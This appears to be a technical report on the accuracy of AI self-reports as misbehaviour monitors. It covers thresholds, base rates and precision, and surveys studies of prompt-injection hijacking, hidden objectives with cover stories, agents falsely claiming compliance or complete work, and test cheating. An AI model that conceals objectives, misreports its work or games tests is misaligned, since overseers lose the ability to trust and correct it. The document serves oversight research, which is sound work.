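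In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how readily they act. Their models had to decide whether a situation called for an action, such as using a tool, not whether they had misbehaved. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers could also move the criterion by adding a direction to a model's activations. For one Mistral model, this raised the share of cases in which it acted from 37% to 55%, while accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. When they trained four models to imitate copies of themselves altered this way, the criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity.

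Some of this reluctance has nothing to do with the evidence. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that answering "No" meant choosing to act. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No". A self-report monitor can use the same check. A model that denies having broken a rule should also answer "yes" when asked whether it followed every rule. If it answers "no" to both, its answers suggest a preference for the word "no" and provide little evidence about its conduct.

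A more capable model does not necessarily report failure more often. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer, each on 361 tasks. The weaker agent solved 113 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it failed 71. A rule that counts such declarations as alarms would have caught some of the first agent's failures and none of the second's.

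A very high *d*′ from a small test calls for caution. If a test produces no false alarms, *z*(*f*) is infinite, so analysts apply a correction. The usual one, described in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half an alarm to the count and one case to the total. Zero false alarms in 100 benign sessions then gives an *f* of 0.5%, and zero in 1,000 gives 0.05%. This difference in test size alone makes *d*′ about 0.7 higher in the larger test.

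### A good curve can hide an unusable alarm

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to what reviewers will face. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured the difference between the two in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted, for example in an email or a web page. The detectors in this study read the record of the agent's tool calls rather than asking the agent to report on itself. The arithmetic of thresholds is the same for self-reports, but the study provides no evidence about how accurate self-reports are.

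One detector, a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent called and how it used them, had an AUC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, it caught 77% of the attacks and flagged 19% of the sessions without an attack. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision is 0.4%. If the equal-spread model is roughly right, an AUC of 0.879 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.65, so a threshold strict enough to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would catch only about 2% of attacks.

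The precision also depended on the choice of benign sessions. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of the "hard negatives", which are benign sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the benign sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. For self-reports, the hard negatives might be sessions with ambiguous instructions, or with tests that fail through no fault of the model, where an anxious-sounding apology could be mistaken for a confession.

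A threshold's false-alarm rate may change when the work changes. When Abbasi and colleagues left one of five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medical work) out of the training data, the share of attack-free sessions flagged in that domain rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. They also tested a monitor that was not trained on either of their benchmarks. After each step, Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged whether the agent was pursuing a goal the user had not set. When one flagged step was enough for an alarm, the monitor flagged 3.8% of benign sessions on one benchmark and 31% of attack-free sessions on the other. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second.

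Published tests rarely reveal this problem, because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

### Choosing the threshold by cost or by review budget

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. Suppose that, given a certain report, the probability of misbehaviour is *q*. Investigating wastes the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − *q*. Ignoring the report incurs the cost of a miss with probability *q*. Investigating is the better choice when

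$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The odds on the left are the odds before the report, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the report. Rearranging gives the rule:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

In the working example, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarms are worth investigating, because the ratio only has to exceed about 10. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the ratio has to exceed about 100, so they aren't worth investigating. A count over a million sessions gives the same answer. There would be 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and missing the 90 would be as bad as 90,000 false alarms in the first case and 9,000 in the second.

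The harm from a miss here means the harm that an investigation would have prevented. If the report comes after an agent has deleted a database, this harm may be much less than the value of the database.

With a graded score, the designer has more choice than investigating every "yes" or none. The rule then applies to the likelihood ratio of a report exactly at the threshold, which in the equal-spread model is

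$$\exp\!\left(d't - \tfrac{1}{2}d'^2\right)$$

Alarms as a group always have a higher likelihood ratio than the weakest alarm. For a monitor with a *d*′ of 3.17, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.0% and a sensitivity of 80%. The alarms as a group then have a likelihood ratio of 77, while the weakest has a ratio of 10. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the monitor is still worth using, but with a stricter threshold that lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.12% and the sensitivity to 55%.

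Few organisations can say how much harm a miss does, but most know how many alarms their staff can check. They can set the threshold so that the expected number of alarms fits this review budget. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this for external monitors by fixing the largest tolerable false-alarm rate and then maximising detection. Its limit of 10% is a convention for comparing monitors. It is far too loose for rare misbehaviour, because it would allow about 100,000 false alarms per million sessions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses only trusted successful runs, and sets the threshold at the score that a chosen share of them exceed. The developer then needs no examples of misbehaviour to set the threshold, but still needs some to measure the sensitivity.

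A review budget implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody has made that judgement explicitly. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 alarms per million sessions and the monitor has a *d*′ of 3.17. The threshold that fits this budget gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.095% and a sensitivity of just over half. By the cost rule, this threshold is right if a miss is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that believes a miss is 1,000 times as bad should be checking about 10,500 alarms per million sessions, roughly ten times its budget.

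The two rules also respond differently to a burst of misbehaviour. Under the cost rule, the threshold falls and the team investigates more reports. A team that reads only the 100 highest-scoring reports each day would still read 100. In the earlier example of 700 attackers in one run, it would leave most of the 630 true alarms unread. A budget therefore needs to allow for extra reviewers when many reports score high.

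### Getting a graded score from a report

A plain yes or no gives a single point on the curve. If the developer can read the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word, they can use the probability of "yes" as a score. A model may answer "no" nearly every time and still give "yes" a somewhat higher probability after misbehaviour, which a threshold of, say, 2% would detect. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, reading these probabilities takes several orders of magnitude less computation than estimating such small shifts from sampled answers. But the probabilities are simple to use only if the model answers without reasoning first, and some commercial services do not provide them.

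Asking the model for a number needs no such access, but models tend to give the same few numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was in its classifications. On one dataset it used eight values, and more than half of its answers were 95%. Small models can be worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of trials.

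A threshold can still work if a model's stated confidence is merely too high. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes badly calibrated confidence from confidence that carries no information, and only the second makes a threshold useless. If a model claimed to be 99% sure of its good conduct after every benign session and 97% sure after every bad one, its numbers would be badly wrong as probabilities, but a threshold of 98% would separate the sessions perfectly. Asking a model about its internal states may also change them. *Don't Ask* (2026) finds that models' numerical ratings of their own affective states mostly reflect the state after the question, with no strong evidence that they track the state before it.

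Self-reported severity has been nearly useless as a score so far. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, models reported 478 cases of misbehaviour that the outside judge rated as medium or high in severity. The models rated 474 of those as low, and they never rated anything as high.

Repeated values are a problem because benign sessions can tie at the top of the scale. Suppose 2% of benign sessions get the highest possible score. A threshold at that score gives a false-alarm rate of 2%, and any stricter threshold raises no alarms, so no threshold gives a rate of 0.01%. Investigating a random half of the tied sessions would halve both the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity, so the precision would not change. A yes/no report is the extreme case because every "yes" is tied.

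Ties can also make a published curve look better than it is if the analyst joins the few real points with straight lines and measures the area underneath. When Merdjanovska and colleagues stopped doing this for a related curve, the method that scored confidence by agreement among repeated answers fell from first to last of the five they compared.

They break ties by weighting each digit of the stated confidence by the probability the model gave it, which increased the number of distinct values on that dataset from eight to 630. But the average AUC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Naagarajan and Streif found a more extreme case with an external judge, a Mistral model that called 99% of agent runs failures. The probability behind its verdict took 642 distinct values, but ranking the runs by that probability did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.433. Finer scores remove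 the minimum that ties set on the false-alarm rate, but they don't add information that the report lacks.

### What a change of prompt can do

Changing the question sometimes improves discrimination itself. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the Qwen model a prompt that included a document about detecting injections, its average probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one. If we treat these averages as *s* and *f*, *d*′ rose from about 0.13 to 2.15. If the prompt had only made the model readier to say "yes", *d*′ would have stayed the same, and a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would have come with a sensitivity of about 1.1%.

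This is a large effect, but these rates are a weak basis for a monitor. They are probabilities averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each injected vector, in a conversation with fixed wording. The experiment therefore does not show how much the probability of "yes" varies between benign sessions, and that variation determines the false-alarm rate in use. The model was also told that half the trials would contain an injection. An accurate prompt for a rare state would have to give a much lower figure, and the model might then answer differently.

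The best wording was also hard to predict. Asking the Qwen model whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning activations, gave a balanced accuracy (the average of *s* and 1 − *f*) of 68% with no document and 84% with a document of meaningless Latin filler. With a poetic document and the original question, the probability of "yes" was 47% when no concept was injected, and injecting one lowered it.

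When a larger Llama model was given the explanatory document that had helped Qwen, its false-positive rate rose to 97%, which reduced its balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%. A developer therefore has to measure both rates again for each combination of prompt and model.

The test most relevant to safety gave a weak result, which the researchers do not count as detection. They injected activations associated with broad misalignment, taken from a model that fine-tuning had caused to misbehave generally. Averaged over prompts, the probability of "yes" to the introspection question rose by at most 2 percentage points, while for unrelated questions with no clear answer it rose by 12 to 17 points.

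### Asking the same question many times

If the model admits a bad state only occasionally, one can ask repeatedly and count the admissions. Suppose it answers "yes" 20% of the time when the state is present and 1% when it is absent. A single question then gives a likelihood ratio of 20, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.2% of alarms would be true. Suppose instead that the question is asked 100 times and six or more "yes" answers raise an alarm. If the answers are independent, the count is binomial. Sensitivity then rises from 20% to 99.998%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.053%, or about 1 in 1,900 benign sessions.

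A threshold of six separates bad sessions from benign ones almost perfectly, but only about 16% of alarms would be true. Six is also too low under the rule that weighs misses against false alarms, because a count of exactly six is about eight times more probable in a benign session than in a bad one. A count of exactly eight is 78 times more probable in a bad session, which is enough to justify an alarm if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the threshold to eight lowers the sensitivity only slightly, to 99.97%, but cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.0008%, so about 92% of alarms are true.

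All of this depends on the answers being independent. If the model gives the same answer throughout a session, the count is always 0 or 100. Sensitivity is then 20% and the false-alarm rate 1%, the same as with a single question.

Models do sometimes settle on one answer when asked repeatedly. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label legal documents, and Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer all twelve times for each of 30 items. Taking three votes per item did not clearly improve accuracy for any of the four models tested, even when the votes came from differently worded prompts.

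More commonly, the answers vary around a tendency that is itself wrong, and averaging them removes the scatter but not the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines this in rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its estimates' deviations from their own average were almost uncorrelated. But the errors of two estimates relative to the true answer correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, because both included the model's underlying error on that question.

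*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the general situation as a hidden rate. The model behaves as if each case had its own randomly drawn probability of a given answer, and each answer were drawn independently with that probability. Suppose the model always wrongly says "yes" in 0.5% of benign sessions, and does so 0.5% of the time in the rest. Its average rate of false answers is about 1%, but asking more times can't bring the false-alarm rate below 0.5% without also missing the bad sessions in which the model always says "yes". With that floor, precision can't exceed about 2% when 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad. For a fixed question that the model answers directly, asking repeatedly is only an inefficient way to estimate the probability of "yes".

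Asking all the questions in one conversation adds another source of dependence between the answers, because earlier answers stay in the model's context. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) proposes measuring this by fixing the first answer as "yes" or "no" and comparing the odds of "yes" to the next question. Asking each question in its own copy of the finished session is safer, but it doesn't remove the errors that the copies share.

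A developer can check for shared errors using only benign sessions. If the answers were independent and 1% of them were false, about one benign session in 2,000 would produce six or more admissions. If ten or twenty in 2,000 do, the false admissions are clustering in particular sessions, and reading those sessions may reveal which instructions or tasks cause them.

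## What accuracy self-reports have shown in tests

In published tests, models have admitted from none to nearly all of what they should have. Most of these tests cover only sessions in which the model misbehaved. Few measure the false-alarm rate, which largely determines whether the alarms are usable when misbehaviour is rare.

### Models trained to confess

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess. A separate reward model scored each confession on whether it listed every instruction the answer should have followed, judged accurately whether the answer followed each one, and mentioned doubtful points. Admitting to a shortcut or other fault never lowered the reward for the answer. OpenAI then ran the model on stress tests that differed from its training material and were designed to provoke scheming, hacking, broken instructions and made-up facts.

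The headline result is a "false negative" rate of 4.4%, averaged over the tests. It is easy to read this as the share of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess, which would make the sensitivity 95.6%. As OpenAI words it, however, a false negative is a case in which the model did not comply and then did not confess. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including the ones in which the model did as it was told. If the model misbehaved in a share *b* of all cases, the sensitivity is

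$$s = 1 - \frac{0.044}{b}$$

| Share of cases with misbehaviour | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 5% | 12% |

The tests are meant to provoke misbehaviour, so *b* was probably well above a tenth. But a low average across tests doesn't rule out a bad result in one of them. Suppose that in one test the model misbehaves in 90% of cases and misbehaves without confessing in 1% of all cases, while in a second test these figures are 8% and 7.8%. The average rate of unconfessed misbehaviour is 4.4%, even though the model confesses to almost none of its misbehaviour in the second test.

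OpenAI gives no matching overall figure for false confessions, meaning confessions to violations that did not happen. These are a real concern because the model goes through its instructions one by one and can wrongly mark any of them as broken. If an answer had to satisfy ten instructions, and the model wrongly marked each one as broken 1% of the time, independently, 9.6% of fully compliant answers would include a false confession. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would then be true, even with a sensitivity of 91%. A developer could avoid many of these false alarms by counting only entries about serious rules as alarms.

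It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and nothing in the training tasks seems to have given the model a reason to lie in its confessions, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The stress tests have a similar weakness, since they provoke bad behaviour in the answer but don't clearly pressure the model to cover it up. The training may only have made the confessions more thorough, or made the model readier to say that it fell short. More thorough confessions would still be useful, but extra readiness would bring more false alarms, and neither change would show how the model reports misbehaviour it has a reason to hide. A more informative test would use a situation in which the model lies in its confessions before the training. OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from confusion, but this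 doesn't show that the model became more honest, because a model with no reason to conceal anything would make only that kind of mistake.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded the model according to the verdicts of a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge, which scored its answers higher while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. The same weak judge also scored the model's confessions, so the model could have learned to fool it there too, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had not complied. This case is more realistic than most because the bad behaviour arose during training without anyone asking for it. We still can't say how much of the honesty came from the confession reward, because a model that had learned the same trick without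 that reward might also have admitted it when asked.

*Spilling the Beans* uses a much cheaper form of training and puts the model under more pressure to lie. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answers a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model hidden objectives in four unrelated tasks:

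- While booking travel for conference visitors, it was to choose only American Airlines, although the airline was far more expensive.
- While planning a day trip, it was to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address.
- While tutoring, it was to get the user to reveal an email address.
- In another tutoring task, it was to make the user receive a suspicious link.

Each of the four tasks had 20 transcripts with the hidden objective and 20 without. For each transcript, the researchers asked the model ten times to choose between a statement that it was pursuing a secret objective and a statement that it wasn't. This gave 80 transcripts of each kind and 1,600 answers in total.

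The result is an average F1 score of 0.98, against 0 for GPT-4.1 without the training, which denied having a secret objective every time. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number (their harmonic mean). When half the cases are bad, it equals

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1 + s + f}$$

The false-alarm rate was between 0% and 1%, depending on the task. Solving for the sensitivity, *s*, gives 96% to 97%. This is the strongest published result for which both rates are known.

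At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, however, a monitor with a sensitivity of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of only about 9%. Among a million sessions, it would catch 970 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the others. Its F1 would fall from 0.98 to 0.16 with no change in the model, because F1 depends on precision, which depends on the base rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would be 49%. The test is too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. On a single task, a 1% rate corresponds to 2 answers out of 200, and those 200 come from only 20 transcripts.

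The test counts an alarm as true if the model received a hidden objective, even if it didn't achieve it. Depending on the task, the model achieved these objectives in 45% to 100% of the transcripts. This definition suits someone looking for dangerous intentions, but someone looking for completed sabotage would have to count some of the true alarms as false.

Part of the improvement may also come from the model becoming less obedient to system instructions. When a system instruction contradicted a user request, the model followed the system instruction 72% of the time before the training and 61% after it. The order to keep the objective secret was itself a system instruction, so a model that follows such instructions less often will reveal the objective more often. *Spilling the Beans* says this probably contributed but was probably not the main cause.

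A developer would not want to deploy the fine-tuned model, because it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it answered falsely 39% of the time. The researchers therefore also left GPT-4.1 unchanged and showed its transcripts to the fine-tuned copy, which answered as if it had done the work. Detection was only slightly worse. This setup is similar to an external monitor that can read the system prompt, and its success suggests that the reports do not depend on special access to the model's own past computation.

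Agents can also be trained to report scheming during the task. Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to do this by calling the report_scheming tool. According to Golchin and Wetter, this training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did.

### Models that decide for themselves whether to report

Golchin and Wetter's own experiment used four models without such training. Each model received 150 cases. In 50, a hint might sway its answer to a maths or science problem. In another 50, the hint looked like a leaked solution. In the other 50, the model might tailor its advice to something like the user's age. GPT-5 then decided which sessions warranted a report. When the models could choose whether to use the reporting tools, they made, on average, about 16% as many reports as there were warranted cases. False or repeated reports can only inflate this figure, so the average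 sensitivity was at most about 16%.

Under pressure the figure rose to about 87% when the models had to use a tool, and to about 147% when their evaluation depended on it. Neither figure is a sensitivity, because each can include reports from sessions that did not warrant one. For example, if 100 sessions warrant a report and 100 do not, a model that files 87 reports has a ratio of 87% whether all of them come from the first group or only 40 do. Its sensitivity is 87% in the first case and 40% in the second. The 147% must include false or repeated reports, and it does not establish how many of the bad sessions the models reported.

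The instructions made false alarms almost unavoidable. The available tools either opened a channel to a monitor or shut one down for the rest of the session, so a model that was told to use at least one tool but had no misbehaviour to report had to file a false report or switch off a monitor. Under that instruction, gpt-oss-120b reported at a rate of about 72%, although only about 57% of its cases warranted a report. If each report came from a different session, at least 15 of every 43 benign sessions raised an alarm, a false-alarm rate of at least 35%. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 sessions involved misbehaviour, at most 0.3% of alarms would be true.

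Golchin and Wetter also conclude that the models never self-reported high-severity misbehaviour, but this is true only in the sense that no model labelled its own conduct as high in severity. The models reported hundreds of more serious cases as low. A monitor would have caught these cases if it treated every report as an alarm, but not if it responded only to reports labelled high.

The choice of recipient also matters. When the models could report to an AI monitor or to a junior, senior or lead human monitor, they sent most reports to the AI or the junior human and almost none to the lead. A developer who counted only reports to the lead would have concluded that the models hardly ever confess.

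### What agents write when they hand in their work

An agent normally ends a task with a report to the user, which gives a developer a self-report without having to ask for one. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how honest these reports are about unfinished work. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a software repository or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. The tasks were feasible, and the prompts did not encourage the agents to cut corners or hide that they had done so. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that occurred nowhere else.

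In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. It admitted this in 152 of them, a sensitivity of about 20%. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 and did not mention the gap in the other 213. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of 61 incomplete runs (41%), while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 3 of 78 (4%). Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

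Smyth and colleagues did not score complete runs for false admissions, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. This hardly matters here because 68% of the reviews were incomplete. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 98% of admissions would be true. A report with no admission is much less informative, since the probability that the review was incomplete is still at least 63% after reading it.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve open models ordinary office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying out a grant with one of two required signatures missing. In the condition relevant here, the software told the agents to finish the task and prompted them to continue if they stopped. A judge model then read a sample of 178 violations and classified the agents' final reports.

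| What the final report did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the violation | 24 | 13% |
| Disclosed it with a justification | 43 | 24% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Falsely reported compliance | 60 | 34% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

Sensitivity depends on which of these rows count as an alarm. It is 13% if only plain disclosures count, 38% if justified ones also count, and 65% if bare descriptions of the action count too. The last option would need a reader who knows the company's rules, since the agent says only what it did. It might also flag many benign sessions, because agents describe permitted actions in the same way.

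Few of these failures happened because the agent didn't know the rule. When the rule was written in an internal document, 98.3% of violations came after it had appeared on the agent's screen, and in 89% of a judged sample the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. In one run, gpt-oss-120b sent a public status update to 6,412 email subscribers without the required sign-off, then listed it in the final report as a draft still waiting for that sign-off. Disclosure rates again varied widely between models. Gemma 4 26B disclosed 1 of its 20 judged violations, while Qwen 3.8 27B disclosed 9 of 10.

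The sample includes only tasks where the agent broke the rule when pushed to finish and followed it otherwise, so the percentages may not hold for violations in general. The breakdown also covers only violations, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, wrote each task in two versions that differ in one fact, such as a message from the owner, which makes a critical action either allowed or forbidden. When four open models took the forbidden action with that fact visible to them, their reports were false in 5% of cases for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse. The two models with the highest rates broke the rules least often, in 2% and 3% of episodes. A report can also omit the action without misrepresenting it, so these figures give only an upper limit on sensitivity, which ranges from 95% for Gemma-4 to 29% for Muse.

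In many of the false reports, the agent had taken an action, asked permission for it as if it hadn't happened yet, and then, after a refusal, told the user that it had been unable to proceed. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked permission after acting, compared with 8% when it had not. Showing the agent an accurate log of its actions before it wrote the report lowered the rate of these false reports after a permission request only from 80% to 71%, so a better memory would not have helped much.

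*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used coding tasks in which one test contradicts the written specification, so an agent that passes every test has cheated by violating the specification. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes. They clearly disclosed the contradiction in 27%, although they had recognised it in their reasoning in 95%.

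That gap may reflect a misunderstanding rather than deliberate concealment. Perhaps the agents took passing the tests to be the real assignment and saw nothing to confess. With one added sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no agent cheated in 280 further episodes. The 27% is also only a rough stand-in for sensitivity, because an agent can disclose a contradiction in the task without admitting that it exploited it.

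Ozer and Nti also asked the models about shortcuts in advance. Answering as themselves, the models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 hypothetical dilemmas. GPT-5.6 never chose one, but then cheated in 86% of the coding episodes. A model's prediction of its own behaviour therefore can't replace a report made afterwards.

### Reports of injected concepts

The injected-concept experiments come closest to a clean measurement of accuracy, because the experimenter knows when the internal state is present and can run as many trials without it as needed. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials, at the best choice of layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. A replication also recorded no false alarms in sets of 30 and 50 control trials.

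A model with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would produce no false alarms in 100 trials more than a third of the time. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and about 17% if it were 0.1%. Because sensitivity is low, even a very small number of false alarms would outnumber the true ones.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 5% of the positive reports from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model would be correct with the explanatory document in its prompt, compared with about 0.15% without it. Neither figure is a good guide to how another model would perform, since the same document made a larger Llama model raise false alarms almost every time.

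These trials tested whether a model can detect a change in its internal state, and none involved misconduct. Detecting a change is only one of the things a model would have to do to report a bad internal state during real use.

### The results side by side

The last column assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000, whatever the share of bad cases was in the test.

| Study and type of report | Bad cases | Sensitivity | Benign cases | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
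|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, trained confessions | share varies by test | 91% if half the cases were bad, 56% if a tenth were | share varies by test | no overall figure | unknown |
| *Spilling the Beans*, trained, hidden objectives | 80 transcripts | 96–97% | 80 transcripts | 0–1% | about 9% at *f* = 1% |
| Golchin and Wetter, optional reporting tool | part of 600 sessions per set-up | at most 16% | the rest of the 600 | not separated from true reports | unknown |
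| Smyth and colleagues, unfinished reviews | 774 runs | 20% (4–41% by model) | 366 runs | not scored | unknown |
| Lee and colleagues, broken office rules | 178 runs | 38% | none scored | not scored | unknown |
| Fayyazi and colleagues, forbidden actions | informed violations by four models | at most 29–95% by model | none scored | not scored | unknown |
| Ozer and Nti, contradictory tests | about 264 episodes | 27% disclosed the contradiction | none scored | not scored | unknown |
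| Lindsey, injected concepts | best setting only | about 20% | 100 trials | 0% observed | 2% if *f* is really 1%, 17% if 0.1% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, injected concepts with document | average probabilities | 39.9% | average probabilities | 0.8% | about 5% |

Only three rows have a usable false-alarm rate, and two of those concern injected concepts. For reports of actual conduct by untrained agents, sensitivity is often poor and the false-alarm rate is unknown. At this base rate, a monitor with the 20% sensitivity that Smyth and colleagues found would need a false-alarm rate of at most 0.02%, or 1 benign session in 5,000, for half of its alarms to be true.

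### What separates good results from poor ones

Training makes the largest visible difference. The same GPT-4.1 went from never admitting a hidden objective to admitting it about 97% of the time after training on only 770 examples about school subjects. But when the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only to admit to them, not to produce them, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model no longer revealed any details of its objectives. *Spilling the Beans* suggests one explanation, which is that GPT-4.1 already answered such questions honestly, so the admissions taught it little unless training had first made it less truthful.

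The admissions also had to match what the model believed. For one version of the training data, the researchers chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Teaching it to call those answers false mostly removed the benefit, while teaching it to call them true restored much of it. A developer who labels training examples by the facts alone may therefore teach the model to say things it does not believe, when self-report monitoring depends on the model saying what it does believe.

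Accuracy also depends on the question. *Spilling the Beans* tried eight questions, and asking directly about a secret objective worked best. General questions about transparency and compliance also worked fairly well, but questions about harm did worse. Some of the objectives, such as booking an overpriced flight, were not obviously harmful, and the researchers suspect that models are reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe. Asking the model to choose between two full statements worked better than asking an open question, and opening with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials and refusals.

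This may be one reason why agents' final reports do so badly. Smyth and colleagues asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review, which let it leave out the files it skipped. A direct question might reveal some of what agents omit. Fayyazi and colleagues mention a controlled exercise in which a model secretly replaced data from a training run with zeros, reported that there had been no errors, and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly. It is less certain that direct questions would also correct the explicit false claims, since the agents that made them had already committed to an answer.

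Models differ greatly in every study that compares them, but a difference found in one test does not reliably appear in another. Four open models were tested in both studies of rule-breaking.

| Model | False reports, Fayyazi and colleagues | False reports, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 5% | 60% (12 of 20) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 71% | 63% (12 of 19) |
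| Qwen 3.8 27B | 46% | 0% (0 of 10) |

Muse was the least truthful of the four models in both sets of tests, and gpt-oss-20b was the second most truthful in both, although its rate of false reports was far higher in the office tasks. Gemma and Qwen swapped first and third place. Small samples and different definitions of a false report could explain some of this. Still, Qwen 3.8 27B disclosed 9 of 10 violations in the office tasks but admitted only 10 of 57 incomplete reviews in the tests by Smyth and colleagues. It would be unwise to assume that a model that is honest in one kind of work will be honest in another.

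Self-reports are less sensitive when a model has a reason to conceal, but results can also be poor without an obvious reason. When prompted to keep a hidden objective secret, GPT-4.1 without special training revealed none of it, while Claude Sonnet 4, also without special training, revealed up to 40% of the details. In the file reviews, the agents hid about four in five gaps, even though the task included no threat or instruction to conceal them. Perhaps their training had rewarded work that looks complete, which would give them a reason to conceal that doesn't appear in the prompt.

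Self-reports face a harder test when the model has a cover story. In one condition of *Spilling the Beans*, the prompt supplied an innocent second objective that the model could mention if it slipped up. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still revealed as much of the true objective on three of the four tasks as it had without the cover story. Claude Sonnet 4 had revealed everything when the researchers began its answer with words like "My secret objective is". Once it had a cover story, it mentioned that story in at least 97% of trials and revealed much less of the true objective on three tasks. A self-report can therefore be correct that the model has a hidden objective but mislead investigators about what that objective is.

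*Spilling the Beans* acknowledges that an order in a prompt may be a rather weak incentive to lie. The 97% sensitivity was therefore measured on a secret the model may have had no strong motive to keep.

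## How many test cases a validation study needs

Several of the tests above recorded no false alarms, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 benign sessions would flag none of the 100 benign sessions in a test about nine times in ten. A developer therefore has to work out in advance how large a test must be to rule out a false-alarm rate that is too high.

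### What a test without errors shows

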